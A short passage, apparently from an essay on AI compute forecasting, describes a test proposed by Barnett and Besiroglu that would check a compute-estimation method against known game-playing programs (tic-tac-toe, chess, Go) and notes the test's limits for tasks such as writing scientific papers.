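Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a cleaner test: use the method to calculate the compute needed for human-level play at tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then compare the results with the compute that successful programs used. This would measure how loose the bound is on tasks where people agree what human-level performance is. It would not show whether the bound is equally loose for writing scientific papers.
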